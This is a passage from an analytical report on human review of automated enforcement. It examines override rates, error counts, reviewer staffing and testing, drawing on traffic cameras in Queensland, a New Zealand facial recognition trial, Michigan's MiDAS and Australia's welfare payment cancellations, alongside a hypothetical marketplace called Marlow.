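Queensland's 95% override rate is partly the result of a deliberate choice, whereas the same rate at Marlow would suggest that the classifier was nearly useless. The Queensland Audit Office explains that the large number of reviews lets people check more of the software's assessments while its accuracy improves. If the operator set the software to flag only the clearest images, the company's staff might drop 20% of the flagged images instead of 95% while being just as careful.

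The figures show that company staff did not approve every case, since that would have sent millions of cases to the revenue office. The 17% is also some evidence that the revenue office does more than confirm the company's decisions, although the office may have dropped some of those 23,000 cases for other reasons, such as an unreadable number plate.

The 114,000 fines include some that the authorities later withdrew, and the number withdrawn would be a useful first indication of how many were wrong. If 1% were wrong, 1,140 fines would have gone to drivers who had not committed the offence.

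Queensland's transport department audits the software every week to check that its results match human assessments. This can reveal a drop in the software's accuracy, but the human assessment counts as the right answer. If the software and a reviewer both mistake a dark wallet for a phone, the audit records agreement. To find such errors, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of fines without knowing the earlier result. The Queensland Audit Office concluded that the department still needs to assess how complete and effective its safeguards are, including human review.

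### How New Zealand's error count grew

In New Zealand, the supermarket company Foodstuffs North Island tested facial recognition in 25 stores from February to September 2024. The software compared shoppers' faces with a watchlist, and staff could approach a person it matched. Two trained staff members had to verify each alert (RNZ, 2025). The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports 225,972,004 scans, including repeated scans of the same people, and 1,742 alerts, or about one alert for every 130,000 scans.

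Staff confirmed 1,208 of the alerts as matches, which leaves 534, or 31%, without a confirmed match. Some shoppers may have left before anyone could check, so the 31% is not the software's error rate. It also combines results from a looser and a stricter setting because, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, the company raised the threshold for an alert from 90% to 92.5% during the trial.

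| | Queensland cameras, 2024 | Foodstuffs North Island trial, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 208.4 million assessments | 226 million face scans |
| Share the machine filtered out | 98.7% | More than 99.999% |
| Share people rejected or did not confirm | About 95% at the company, then about 17% at the revenue office | 31% |
| Resulting actions | 114,000 fines | Staff approached someone after about half of the alerts |
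| Known errors | No separate count; the total includes withdrawn fines | Nine people wrongly approached, and more than 100 cases with unclear records |
| Who measured the errors | Weekly audits compare the software with people | The company, then its evaluator, then the Privacy Commissioner |

Foodstuffs North Island and the evaluator of its facial recognition trial reported different numbers of errors. When the trial ended in September 2024, the company reported one misidentification and four cases in which staff established a customer's identity after speaking to them. In December, the evaluator, the analytics firm Scarlatti, reported that nine people had been wrongly approached, two of whom staff had asked to leave, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024).

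The commissioner's inquiry reported up to 13 failures of the two-person check. *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, by Sagen, quotes a passage describing these as cases in which staff approached someone without two people verifying the match, or discovered afterwards that they had the wrong person. In the terms used for Marlow, some of these are failures of the gate and others are failures of judgement, and a single total doesn't show which would be more useful to fix.

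The same passage lists a further 104 cases with inadequate notes. In 70, the notes did not make clear whether the person was a match or whether staff had approached them. In 31, staff had approached the person but had not recorded a match. The other three had similar gaps. Sagen adds the 104 to the 13 and counts 117 potential failures. A missing note does not mean that staff approached an innocent shopper, but the company cannot use these cases as evidence of success either.

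The error rate also depends on the denominator. Foodstuffs North Island claimed to have "gotten it right over 98% of the time", citing all 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed only 1,208 of them, so 98% cannot be the software's accuracy. The share of approaches that were wrong is more useful for the people affected. Nine errors in roughly 870 approaches is about 1%. The share would be about 5% if all 13 failures and all 31 approaches without a recorded match involved the wrong person. The records do not show where in that range the true figure lies.

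Scarlatti attributed all nine wrongful approaches to a failure in the human process. This explains only part of the problem, because when an alert is about the wrong person, the software has made an error before the staff fail to catch it. The staff may also have lacked the means to catch it. Sagen reports that the inquiry named the company's failure to check for low-quality watchlist images as one of four factors in a serious misidentification. Two people who compare a shopper with the same poor photograph can easily make the same mistake.

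The records don't show whether some groups suffered more of these errors. Before the trial, the Privacy Commissioner had expressed particular concern about Māori, Pasifika, Indian and Asian shoppers. In the best-known case, according to Consumer NZ, a store in Rotorua barred a Māori woman even though she had shown identification. The ethnicity of the other four people in the company's early count is unknown.

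The commissioner found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act, but Sagen disputes this. The company says it has since given staff more training and changed its verification process. Sagen also cites the evaluator's best judgement that facial recognition most likely makes false approaches more common, because staff approach more people. Even if the error rate per approach stays low, the number of people wrongly approached can rise with the number of alerts.

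### Michigan's cases with and without staff

Few organisations publish separate error rates for automatic and human-approved actions. Michigan's unemployment agency did so after a scandal over its fraud detection system, MiDAS. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the system compared claimants' statements with employers' wage reports and decided many of the resulting fraud cases by itself. After a change of leadership, the agency re-examined the fraud penalty cases that claimants had not appealed.

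The results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency had decided the case | Cases reviewed | Share of fraud findings reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| The program opened the case and an investigator handled it | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

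The plaintiffs in a lawsuit alleged different error rates, "over 93%" without human involvement and "approximately 50%" with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). The 93% matches an early, partial review that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* reports that the state had found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases. If all of those cases belong to the computer-only group in the final review, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining 17,800. In that case, the cases it examined first were not typical of the rest, and extending the 93% to the whole group would have overstated the error rate.

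According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, residents in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not due but had not intended to commit fraud. The fraud penalties were still wrongful, because they punished an intention these residents did not have.

The error rate was 85% in the computer-only group and 44% in the group with investigators, but the investigators may not account for the whole difference, because nobody assigned the cases to the two groups at random. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS sent claimants a questionnaire when it found a discrepancy. Anyone who failed to answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, received a fraud finding by default. The computer-only group therefore probably contains many people who never responded, perhaps because they had not seen the questionnaire. People who answered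 may have given investigators facts to work with, and their cases may also have differed in other ways before an investigator saw them.

The comparison also leaves out the investigators' successes. The review covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so if an investigator cleared someone in 2014, that case appears in neither row. How much this matters depends on what reached the investigators. Suppose they received 1,000 cases, of which 850 were wrong, the same share as in the computer-only group, and upheld all 150 correct ones. For 44% of the penalties to be wrong, about 118 wrong cases must have got past them:

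```
118 ÷ (118 + 150) ≈ 44%
```

The investigators would then have caught 732 of 850 errors, or 86%. If instead only 44% of the cases were wrong when they arrived, the investigators could have approved every case and produced the same final figure. The published data fit both possibilities.

The boundary between the groups is itself uncertain. In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* that roughly 28,000 cases had "some level of staff involvement". By August the count had fallen to 22,589, although the total under review had grown. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, human involvement could be established from the system's records only if a staff member had edited the file. An employee who read the whole file but changed nothing would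 leave no such evidence, while one who corrected a date might count as involved. If the agency sorted its cases by whether the file had been edited, its two groups are a poor guide to which cases staff reviewed.

The comparison is therefore only suggestive. The second row alone, however, shows that investigators handled about 9,900 cases in which the agency later withdrew the fraud finding. They may have caught other errors, but wrongful penalties still occurred on a large scale despite their involvement.

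### When only a rejection needs a reason

The rules for recording a decision can also change the figures. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration action officials should consider next. The department told the ICO that the tool applies business rules. The recommendations include enforcement actions against adults and children, according to Eastern Eye (2024), and the government maintains that an official reviews each one.

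Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained documents about the tool, found that officials must give an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. They also have longer to change a rejection than to change an acceptance. The group argues that officials with targets and backlogs will be tempted to rubber-stamp recommendations. It complained to the data protection regulator in August 2025. The annexes to its *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) include training guides and manuals for the tool.

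Officials' explanations can help engineers find faults, but requiring them only for rejections distorts the data. Suppose that, under the same design at Marlow, reviewers doubt 80 of 1,000 proposals. Writing a reason takes three minutes, so they approve 30 of these anyway and reject 50. The override rate is then 5% instead of 8%, and a manager who sees only the rate may conclude that the classifier has become more accurate.

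Reviewers have longer to change rejections than approvals, which can lower the recorded rate further. If supervisors persuade reviewers to reverse ten of the 50 rejections after the period for changing approvals has ended, and the system keeps only the final status, the rate falls to 4%. A reviewer who realises too late that she approved a wrongful suspension cannot change her decision. The records therefore omit some of the reviewers' doubts, and these omissions make the software look more accurate.

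An auditor could read why a reviewer rejected each of 40 proposals but would find no reasons for the 960 approvals, which are the decisions that could harm someone. Marlow could require a short reason for every decision or, if reviewers lack time, for all rejections and a random tenth of approvals. It should also record each change to a decision, with the time, instead of overwriting the earlier one. These measures would make the override rate easier to interpret.

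Because the Home Office's design makes rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it, a high acceptance rate would be weak evidence of either careful review or accurate software. The design alone does not show that officials accept bad recommendations. They may reject many despite the extra work, or the recommendations may usually be sound.

### Errors and comparisons missing from the data

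A driver who pays a mistaken fine for using a phone because contesting it is too much trouble leaves the same record as a driver who was on the phone. A shopper whom staff wrongly turn away may go to another store without complaining. If an organisation counts only reported errors, its error rate will look lowest where complaining is hardest.

In Michigan, claimants had resolved 4,955 fraud cases through appeals and left another 62,784 unchallenged. When the agency re-examined the unchallenged cases, it reversed about 70% of them, so the lack of an appeal was poor evidence that a finding was right. The agency learned this only because it reopened cases that nobody had appealed. An organisation can do the same with a random sample long before there is a scandal.

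Error counts alone can't show whether human approval makes enforcement more accurate. At Marlow, software freezes payments automatically, while reviewers approve permanent suspensions. If 8% of the freezes and 2% of the suspensions turn out to be wrong, the difference may come from the reviewers, from stronger evidence in the suspension cases, or from a stricter definition of error for one penalty.

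Marlow can avoid part of this problem by comparing the software with its reviewers on the same cases. It keeps every proposal, including the rejected ones, and has experts judge a random sample without seeing the reviewer's decisions. In the careful reviewer's week, 5% of the proposals are wrong before review and 1.1% of the approved suspensions are wrong after it. Both figures come from the same 1,000 cases, so a difference between groups of cases cannot explain the improvement.

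The payment freezes involve no human decision to compare. Marlow could send a randomly chosen tenth of the proposed freezes to a reviewer before they take effect and let the rest proceed as usual. Experts would then judge a sample from both groups, again including the freezes that reviewers rejected. Random assignment would make the two groups similar on average, though reviewers who know about the trial may take more care than they normally would. The experts would also need facts from outside the file, in case the file is wrong.

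## Who reviews and what adequate review costs

Expert samples and random trials measure how well reviewers work in the time they have. That time depends mainly on how many reviewers the organisation employs, so a short calculation can show, before any testing, that careful review is impossible.

### The staffing arithmetic

Suppose Marlow grows until its software makes 10,000 proposals a day. A reviewer needs four minutes per proposal to read the complaints, check the login history and write a reason. After breaks, training and meetings, she has six hours left in a shift for reviewing.

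```
10,000 proposals × 4 minutes = 40,000 minutes
40,000 ÷ 360 minutes per reviewer = 111.1, so 112 reviewers
```

If Marlow has only 20 reviewers, they have 7,200 minutes between them, or 43 seconds per case. The login history alone takes 40 seconds to load, which leaves at most three seconds for everything else. The ICO advises that caseloads should leave enough time, and although it gives no figure, three seconds is too little under any reading of that advice.

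Marlow needs 112 reviewers on duty. If the queue runs seven days a week, and each reviewer works five days and misses a tenth of her shifts through leave or illness, Marlow has to employ about 175 reviewers.

Even 112 reviewers on duty are too few, because they can handle only 10,080 cases a day, 80 more than the usual volume. Suppose a wave of stolen passwords raises the volume to 15,000 cases a day for five days. The backlog would reach 24,600 cases, and the reviewers would need more than 300 days to clear it. With 123 reviewers, the backlog would reach 19,650 cases and take less than three weeks to clear.

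The next table uses invented values for the cost of a reviewer (€240 a day), the number of wrong proposals (500 of the 10,000) and the catch rates (20% and 80%).

| | 20 reviewers | 112 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 43 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Cost per day | €4,800 | €26,880 |
| Wrong proposals caught | 100 | 400 |
| Wrongful suspensions | 400 | 100 |
| Cost per error caught | €48 | €67 |

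The small team wrongly suspends four times as many sellers as the larger one, although it looks more efficient if you read only the last row. The other 92 reviewers catch 300 more errors, at about €74 per error. Marlow has to decide whether preventing a wrongful suspension is worth that much.

### How a queue leads to default approval

If the 20 reviewers spend the full four minutes on each case, they finish 1,800 cases a day and leave 8,200 unreviewed. After five days, 41,000 cases are waiting, which is 23 days of work. Meanwhile, the fraudsters in the queue keep taking buyers' money. The buyers complain, but the honest sellers don't because they don't know they are in the queue.

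Approving every overdue proposal under this pressure would wrongly suspend about 410 sellers a day without anyone having looked at their cases. Rejecting them all would be wrong far more often, because 95% of the proposals are correct. By the threshold rule from the section on experiments, blanket rejection does less harm than blanket approval only if a wrongful ban is more than 19 times as harmful as sparing a fraudster.

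*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) recommends that agencies consider the opposite default for public benefits, presuming in the claimant's favour when they can't provide timely oversight. The report draws on a workshop with benefit recipients, advocates, officials, and legal and technical experts, but doesn't test the rule. The rule has a clear advantage in benefits work because the agency that decides on staffing would also bear the consequences of having too few staff. At Marlow, buyers would bear them unless the company also paused the seller's new listings.

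### Four ways to reduce the pressure

Marlow could raise the classifier's threshold until only 1,800 proposals a day remain, which 20 reviewers can handle properly. Fraudsters who score below the new threshold would keep trading. The remaining proposals would probably contain a smaller share of errors, and reviewers miss errors more easily when they are rarer.

Marlow could also sort the queue by severity. If 1,000 of the proposals are permanent bans, giving each four minutes uses 4,000 of the 7,200 minutes and leaves 21 seconds for each of the others. The risk is in how Marlow defines severity. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Meta's technology orders content for review by severity, virality and likelihood of a violation. Severity here means the harm a post could do, as with terrorism or suicide. Such a queue protects the public, but it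 doesn't give priority to the person with the most to lose from a mistaken penalty. Marlow would need a second ranking based on how much the penalty harms the seller, and a payment freeze might come near the top.

Acting more slowly lets the team move some work from a busy week to a quiet one. It cannot fix a permanent shortage of reviewers, because the queue then grows every day and fraud victims wait longer for help.

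Adding staff is the only one of the four options that gives every proposal enough time without letting more fraud through. It costs the most, and rapid hiring brings in people with little training. A company that needs reviewers quickly may turn to a contractor.

### Choosing the reviewers

A contractor can often supply reviewers in many languages and handle a surge in cases. But if Marlow pays per closed case, the contractor earns more when its staff hurry, and those staff may have no way to tell Marlow's engineers about a recurring fault. The EDPS reports that large technology companies often outsource content moderation to firms with poor working conditions, where people judge flagged posts within seconds, often without mental health support. It considers stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours the basis of effective oversight. This is plausible, but the EDPS does not compare error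 rates between employees and contractors. Marlow could do so by planting the same errors in both groups' cases.

Specialists know what an ordinary case looks like in their field. The EDPS notes that people who feel unqualified tend to defer to a system's apparent expertise, and Meta says that its reviewers often specialise in certain policy areas and regions. But small specialist teams have little spare capacity. In 2024, TikTok had six moderators for Estonian and eight for Croatian, who also handled Serbian posts (Euronews, 2024). Round-the-clock cover takes 21 shifts a week, and six people working five shifts each provide 30. If TikTok wanted such cover in Estonian, most shifts would have only one speaker, who could not get a second opinion. Generalists can work anywhere in the queue, but they may miss a threat that depends on slang, or mistake a joke for a threat.

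Two reviewers catch more errors than one if each can stop a suspension. Suppose each catches 60% of wrong proposals and mistakenly rejects 5% of correct ones. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84% of the wrong proposals (1 − 0.4²) but also reject almost 10% of the correct ones (1 − 0.95²). Shared training makes their mistakes less independent, which reduces the gain. With two reviewers per case, Marlow would need 223 people on duty instead of 112. If it hired nobody, each reviewer would have half as long per case. The EDPS considers it suitable for a second person to check the first one's decision when there is time for reflection, but this loses the independence of blind review because the second person knows what the first decided.

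Reviewers also need a manager who can accept their overrides. Reviewers in the fraud team learn quickly how thieves operate, but the head of that team answers for fraud losses and may see each override as a criticism of the software. Reviewers in a legal or customer-protection department avoid this conflict but hear about new schemes later. In Poland's employment services, according to the EDPS, local managers who discouraged overrides feared scrutiny from higher authorities, so moving reviewers to another manager would not have helped if the new manager had the same fear.

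The EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to limit terms in oversight roles or rotate the people who hold them. Rotation weakens reviewers' loyalty to the team they review, but it also leaves them with less experience. An outside body, such as the Oversight Board, is more independent. It can examine rules and a few cases, but it can't work through a daily queue.

### What platforms disclose about their moderators

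The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report the number, qualifications and language skills of their moderators, and accuracy rates for each official EU language. According to the trade publication Social Media Today, TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in its report on the first half of 2026, a fall of 41%, though the latest figure was 64 higher than in the previous report. Social Media Today also found that Meta's number fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report.

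Both companies rely heavily on software. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. Meta had earlier outlined plans to replace human moderators with AI. It says in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it is beginning to deploy more advanced AI systems, which it had tested for more accurate enforcement. Social Media Today suggests this may explain the fall in staff, but the figures alone can't confirm it.

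The work that remains for people is uneven. In the first half of 2025, software carried out 19.3 million of the 23.8 million removals of ordinary, unpaid content on Facebook in the EU. These shares come from Meta's counts:

| Reason for removal | Removals | Share automated |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% |
| Fraud and deception | 592,544 | 54% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% |
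| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% |

Spam makes up nearly half of all removals, so the overall rate of 81% is a poor guide to how Facebook treats someone it accuses of bullying. The company also says that people review every notice of illegal content except duplicates, which receive the original decision. Users sent about 654,000 such notices in those six months, or 3,600 a day. At four minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 40 reviewers a day. A company with thousands of moderators can clearly afford full human review of a limited class of cases.

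None of these figures shows how long a moderator has for each case. When a company halves its staff, moderators have twice as long per case if the human workload falls by three quarters, but half as long if it stays the same.

The disclosures have also been unreliable. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a study of the first audits under the act, found that almost half of the very large platforms did not fully meet the duty to report on their moderators. Booking.com disclosed no qualifications and left out accuracy rates for five languages. Amazon sorted its figures by store instead of by language. Meta admitted miscalculating its moderator figures in its reports of October 2023 and April 2024. These faults predate the latest numbers, but they are a reason to treat small changes with caution.

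### Pressures that staff numbers miss

A reviewer with four minutes may still approve a proposal she doubts. The EDPS lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers flawed or misleading. The right-hand column gives an example of how each could fail at Marlow.

| Assumption | How it could fail at Marlow |
|---|---|
| The system will operate in the conditions its designers expected | Thieves adopt a method that the classifier has never met |
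| It will pass unusual cases to a person | It gives an unfamiliar case a confident score |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | The reviewer reads the complaints in the light of the score |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Managers count every click as a human decision |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | A reviewer fears the consequences of an override |
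| People and machines work better together | Review slows the response to fraud without catching errors |
| Reviewers have suitable means to override | Rejecting a ban takes six screens |
| Explanations improve oversight | A plausible summary makes a wrong ban look right |
| Oversight can make up for a system's faults | Managers postpone repairs because reviewers will catch the errors |
| Reviewers know what to do | No one has told them when to reject |
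| Reviewers are able to do it | Attention fades after 200 similar cases |
| Reviewers' intentions fit the role | A bonus for closed cases rewards speed |

Fear of blame mostly discourages reviewers from overriding the system. If a reviewer rejects a ban and the seller then cheats buyers, the decision can be traced to her. If she approves a wrongful ban, she can say that she followed the system, and the seller may never appeal. The EDPS observes that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. It advises organisations to look for the causes of a failure in alerts, procedures and screens before blaming the operator.

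Targets can have the same effect even on people with the power and knowledge to object. The EDPS reports that many employees in Australia's welfare debt system processed debt notices without proper review because policies and targets put volume before accuracy. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban therefore advise agencies not to reward fast decisions and to increase staff as caseloads rise. They also warn that the cost of oversight will probably offset some of the savings agencies expect from automation.

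Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, adds that deferring to the machine can be rational for an official who is short of time and whose superiors value output. In his research, people came to rely more on assistants that gave direct answers, and this reliance made them worse at noticing even obvious errors later. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, but it suggests that a reviewer's results in her first month may not predict her results after a year. Marlow can test for this by comparing catch rates on planted errors by length of service.

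### Sampling low-severity actions or reviewing every one

The volume of minor actions is the main argument for sampling. A reviewer who works 125 days in half a year has 45,000 productive minutes. At four minutes per removal, reviewing TikTok's 104 million removals would take about 9,200 reviewers, two and a half times its EU moderators. At one minute each, it would take about 2,300, fewer than TikTok has in the EU, but those moderators also have other work, such as judging posts that stay up.

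Reviewing only a sample takes far less time. TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today, which does not say who confirmed them. Experts could measure such a rate to within about 0.3 percentage points by re-examining 10,000 random removals, which would take 111 working days in total at four minutes each. Reviewers who no longer had to handle routine approvals could spend their time on serious penalties.

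One argument for reviewing every action is that a sample misses most of the people affected by errors. If 2.4% of TikTok's automated removals in the first half of 2026 were wrong, there would be about 2.3 million wrongful removals, and the sample of 10,000 would find about 240 of them. The EDPS points out that sampling usually finds errors only after they have caused harm, and that people outside the sample may have no immediate remedy. Those people depend on the complaints system, and KPMG reports that complaint handling was among the duties with the most negative audit opinions in a recent round of Digital Services Act audits.

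However, requiring people to review everything protects no one if reviewers have only 43 seconds per case. Marlow's 20 reviewers would then sign off on 400 wrongful suspensions. Full review makes sense for actions that take away someone's income, benefits or account, provided that the organisation pays for the time. Sampling is easier to defend for post removals that the platform can reverse within an hour. If several removals add up to a ban, a person should check them before the ban takes effect.

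The EDPS recommends higher sampling rates for risky cases and low-confidence cases. Marlow should add a purely random sample, because a high-confidence score can be wrong, as the camera seller's was.

### Who owns the tests and who can stop the system

The head of enforcement should not run the tests of her own approval step. She would have to report her team's failures, and she could reduce their number by planting errors that are easy to catch. Her reviewers still have to help, because they know what a realistic case looks like. Marlow could ask them to build the cases and let a small team under the head of internal audit choose, plant and score them. Engineers who did not write the account service should run the software tests.

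The results should go to reviewers so they can learn, to engineers so they can repair faults, and to the board so it can decide on staffing. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of a system that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. They argue that staff with authority over the system should correct the system itself, so that caseworkers don't have to adjust each case. Those senior staff should also investigate a sudden fall in overrides, with technical advice from someone independent of the vendor. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also want benefit recipients to have a formal role, with at least the power to obtain information from the agency and its contractors. The EDPS adds regular external audits that cover the reviewers as well as the technology.

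Reviewers who can only give advice may have no effect. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. A system can also fail after passing the tests that Green wants before adoption.

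Marlow should therefore name an officer on every shift who can halt suspensions without asking the fraud team. It should write down the triggers in advance, because a halt costs money and everyone will find reasons to wait. One suspension without a valid approval could be enough to close the route that produced it. If reviewers catch fewer than 60 of 100 planted errors, Marlow could halt permanent bans until someone finds the cause. The head of internal audit, not the head of enforcement, would confirm the repair before a restart.

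Halting the system also requires a fallback. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say that staff must be able to switch efficiently to a process run only by people if the system fails. With 20 reviewers, Marlow could handle at most 1,800 of its 10,000 daily cases this way, and probably fewer without the software's summaries. It would need to decide beforehand which cases to handle and how to protect the buyers in the rest.

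## How wrongful actions came to light and were corrected

An officer who can halt a system still has to decide when a warning is serious enough to do so. In September 2023, outside lawyers told Australia's employment department that its software might be cancelling welfare payments unlawfully, and the department took almost ten months to stop the cancellations. The fullest account is *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies.

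### A cancellation that nobody decided on

People who receive income support in Australia have to carry out tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has set the penalties for those who don't. Contractors known as employment service providers record missed tasks as demerits. After five demerits, the agency Services Australia assesses whether the person can meet the requirements. Anyone it finds capable enters the "Penalty Zone".

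In the Penalty Zone, a person loses one week's payment for the first failure without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment for the second. After a third, the payment stops, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and Services Australia for the payments. Both rely on a large, mostly automated computer system.

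Until April 2022, the law required the head of the department to reduce or cancel the payment once a decision-maker found persistent failures and no reasonable excuse. An amendment that took effect on 8 April changed "must" to "may", so someone had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate even if the recipient had no excuse. The memorandum accompanying the bill gave the example of a person who misses a morning appointment with a provider but attends later that day.

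The agencies updated one legal instrument but did not change the software or the procedure for staff. A Services Australia officer still investigated whether the person had an excuse. If the officer was not satisfied, she recorded the failure, and the system cancelled the payment at once. The software did not let officers make a decision about the penalty, and they did not try to make one. Australian law allows the department to use computer programs for social security decisions, but this software was applying a rule that Parliament had replaced.

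A person therefore reviewed the excuse but not the penalty. The officers seem to have taken that review seriously. *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2025) reports that they investigated 18,170 failures reported by providers between April 2022 and July 2024 and rejected 27% of them. A manager could have presented that override rate as proof of independent human review, but it did not cover the decision that the amendment had added. Ordinary reconciliation could also have missed the fault, because an authorised officer had made an entry before each cancellation. An auditor would have needed to look for a record of the decision to cancel, separate from the finding about the excuse.

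The system cancelled 985 payments in this way, affecting 964 people. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* gives the number of people as 9,642, apparently because "964" is followed by the footnote mark 2 in the Ombudsman's first report. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* confirms the lower number.

First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but, on average, 16% of people using the employment service. Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness. The main unemployment payment was below the poverty line, so probably few of them had enough savings to cover four weeks without it.

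### Why the checks missed the fault

The misunderstanding began when officials drafted the amendment. DEWR told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice, so nobody planned to change any processes. The department's policy team assumed its lawyers knew how the automation worked. The lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording implied. They did not consider its effect on automated cancellations.

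Services Australia came close to noticing the problem. In April 2021 it asked DEWR what removing "must" would mean and said a meeting on this and other questions was "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR repeated that the bill would support existing processes, and the government introduced it a month later. The Ombudsman found no record of how Services Australia had analysed the question and no sign that it raised further concerns.

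Both agencies also had quality checks. DEWR reviewed demerits, trained decision-makers and tested each software release against its "business rules", the department's specification of what the system should do. The Ombudsman could not be sure that these tests compared the software with the law. If the business rules still required automatic cancellation, software that cancelled automatically would pass the tests.

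Services Australia had a system for checking whether legislation supported its decisions, and a team that investigated serious harm to customers. The Ombudsman thought neither was likely to have found the fault, because the agency assumed automatic cancellation was lawful. A checker who shared this assumption would have found the evidence about the excuse sufficient and passed the case.

A test based on the amended law could have exposed the fault before the first cancellation. The tester would record that a fictional job seeker had no reasonable excuse, then try to decide against cancelling the payment. The payment should then continue, but the real system would have stopped it before the tester could make that decision.

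The records contained another clue. Once the law allows officers to let people keep their payments after a third failure without an excuse, a few people should keep them. If everyone in that position still loses the payment two years after the law changes, either no case deserved leniency or officers are not considering it. DEWR could have found out which by asking ten officers how they decide.

The 2022 act also required the head of DEWR to issue a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on matters such as natural justice and transparency. This safeguard might have helped, but the department postponed its draft after the inquiry into an earlier scandal so that the framework would match government-wide rules on automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that the department could have issued the framework and revised it later.

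### Five faults the department found itself

DEWR did find other errors in the same system. The table lists them with the missing decision, along with a test that could have caught each one.

| Fault | People affected | Test that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Two errors kept people in the Penalty Zone too long | 1,165 | Move the clock past three months of full compliance and check that the person has left the zone |
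| The repairs to those errors kept people in the zone after the removal of a demerit | 73, with 99 wrong penalties | Remove a demerit that should end the person's time in the zone, and check that it does |
| People entered the zone before their capability assessment was complete | 88 | Leave the assessment open and check that the person stays out |
| The 28-day limit for reconnecting with a provider ran from the wrong notice, so people had two days less | Not known in November 2024 | Send the two notices two days apart and set the clock between the two deadlines |
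| Nobody decided whether to cancel | 964 | Record that there is no excuse, then decline to cancel |

The department identified all the faults in the first four rows, though sometimes slowly. Premature entries to the Penalty Zone had been possible since July 2018, but analysts didn't find them until May 2024, when they compared the business rules with the way the system worked. The outside lawyers found the last fault while advising on another matter. The software was behaving as DEWR intended, so finding this fault required reading the statute without assuming that the department had read it correctly.

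Later reviewers found broader problems. In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte concluded that nobody could give assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions. The system's logic did not match the policy or the intent of the law, and repeated changes had made it unstable. Adding the missing option for officers to spare someone would not be enough to fix it.

The earlier Robodebt scandal involved an automated welfare debt scheme in which many employees processed notices without proper review. The scheme spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight. For example, if a woman earned A$39,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June, averaging would give her an income of A$1,500 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. The system would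 then calculate that she owed money.

A tester who calculated the woman's entitlement by hand from the law would have found the fault from this one case. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme concluded that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". Human reviewers would have helped only if they had payslips for each fortnight and permission to reject the averaged figure. A careful reviewer who saw only that figure could have confirmed the debt in good faith.

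The Royal Commission reported in July 2023. Two months later, the lawyers warned DEWR about the cancellations.

### From the warning to the pause

DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice on the warning. It received a draft of the advice in March 2024. The head of the department paused cancellations for persistent failures on 4 July, and DEWR received the final version of the advice in September.

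The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused the cancellations as soon as it heard of the risk, but concluded that the draft advice was enough to act on. By waiting, the department left job seekers to bear the risk instead of bearing it itself. The 985 cancellations happened over about 27 months, an average of roughly 36 a month. If they were evenly spread, about 350 came after the lawyers' warning and more than 100 after the draft advice.

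An unlawful cancellation left a person without income for at least four weeks, a greater harm than the money the government would have lost through an unnecessary pause. The department still had reasons to wait before pausing cancellations in September 2023, because it had not yet examined the legal question raised in the warning, and a pause would let some people who had repeatedly ignored their obligations keep their payments. Under the threshold rule for single proposals, if a wrongful cancellation is four times as harmful as a wrongful payment, a 20% chance that the cancellations are unlawful is enough to justify a pause.

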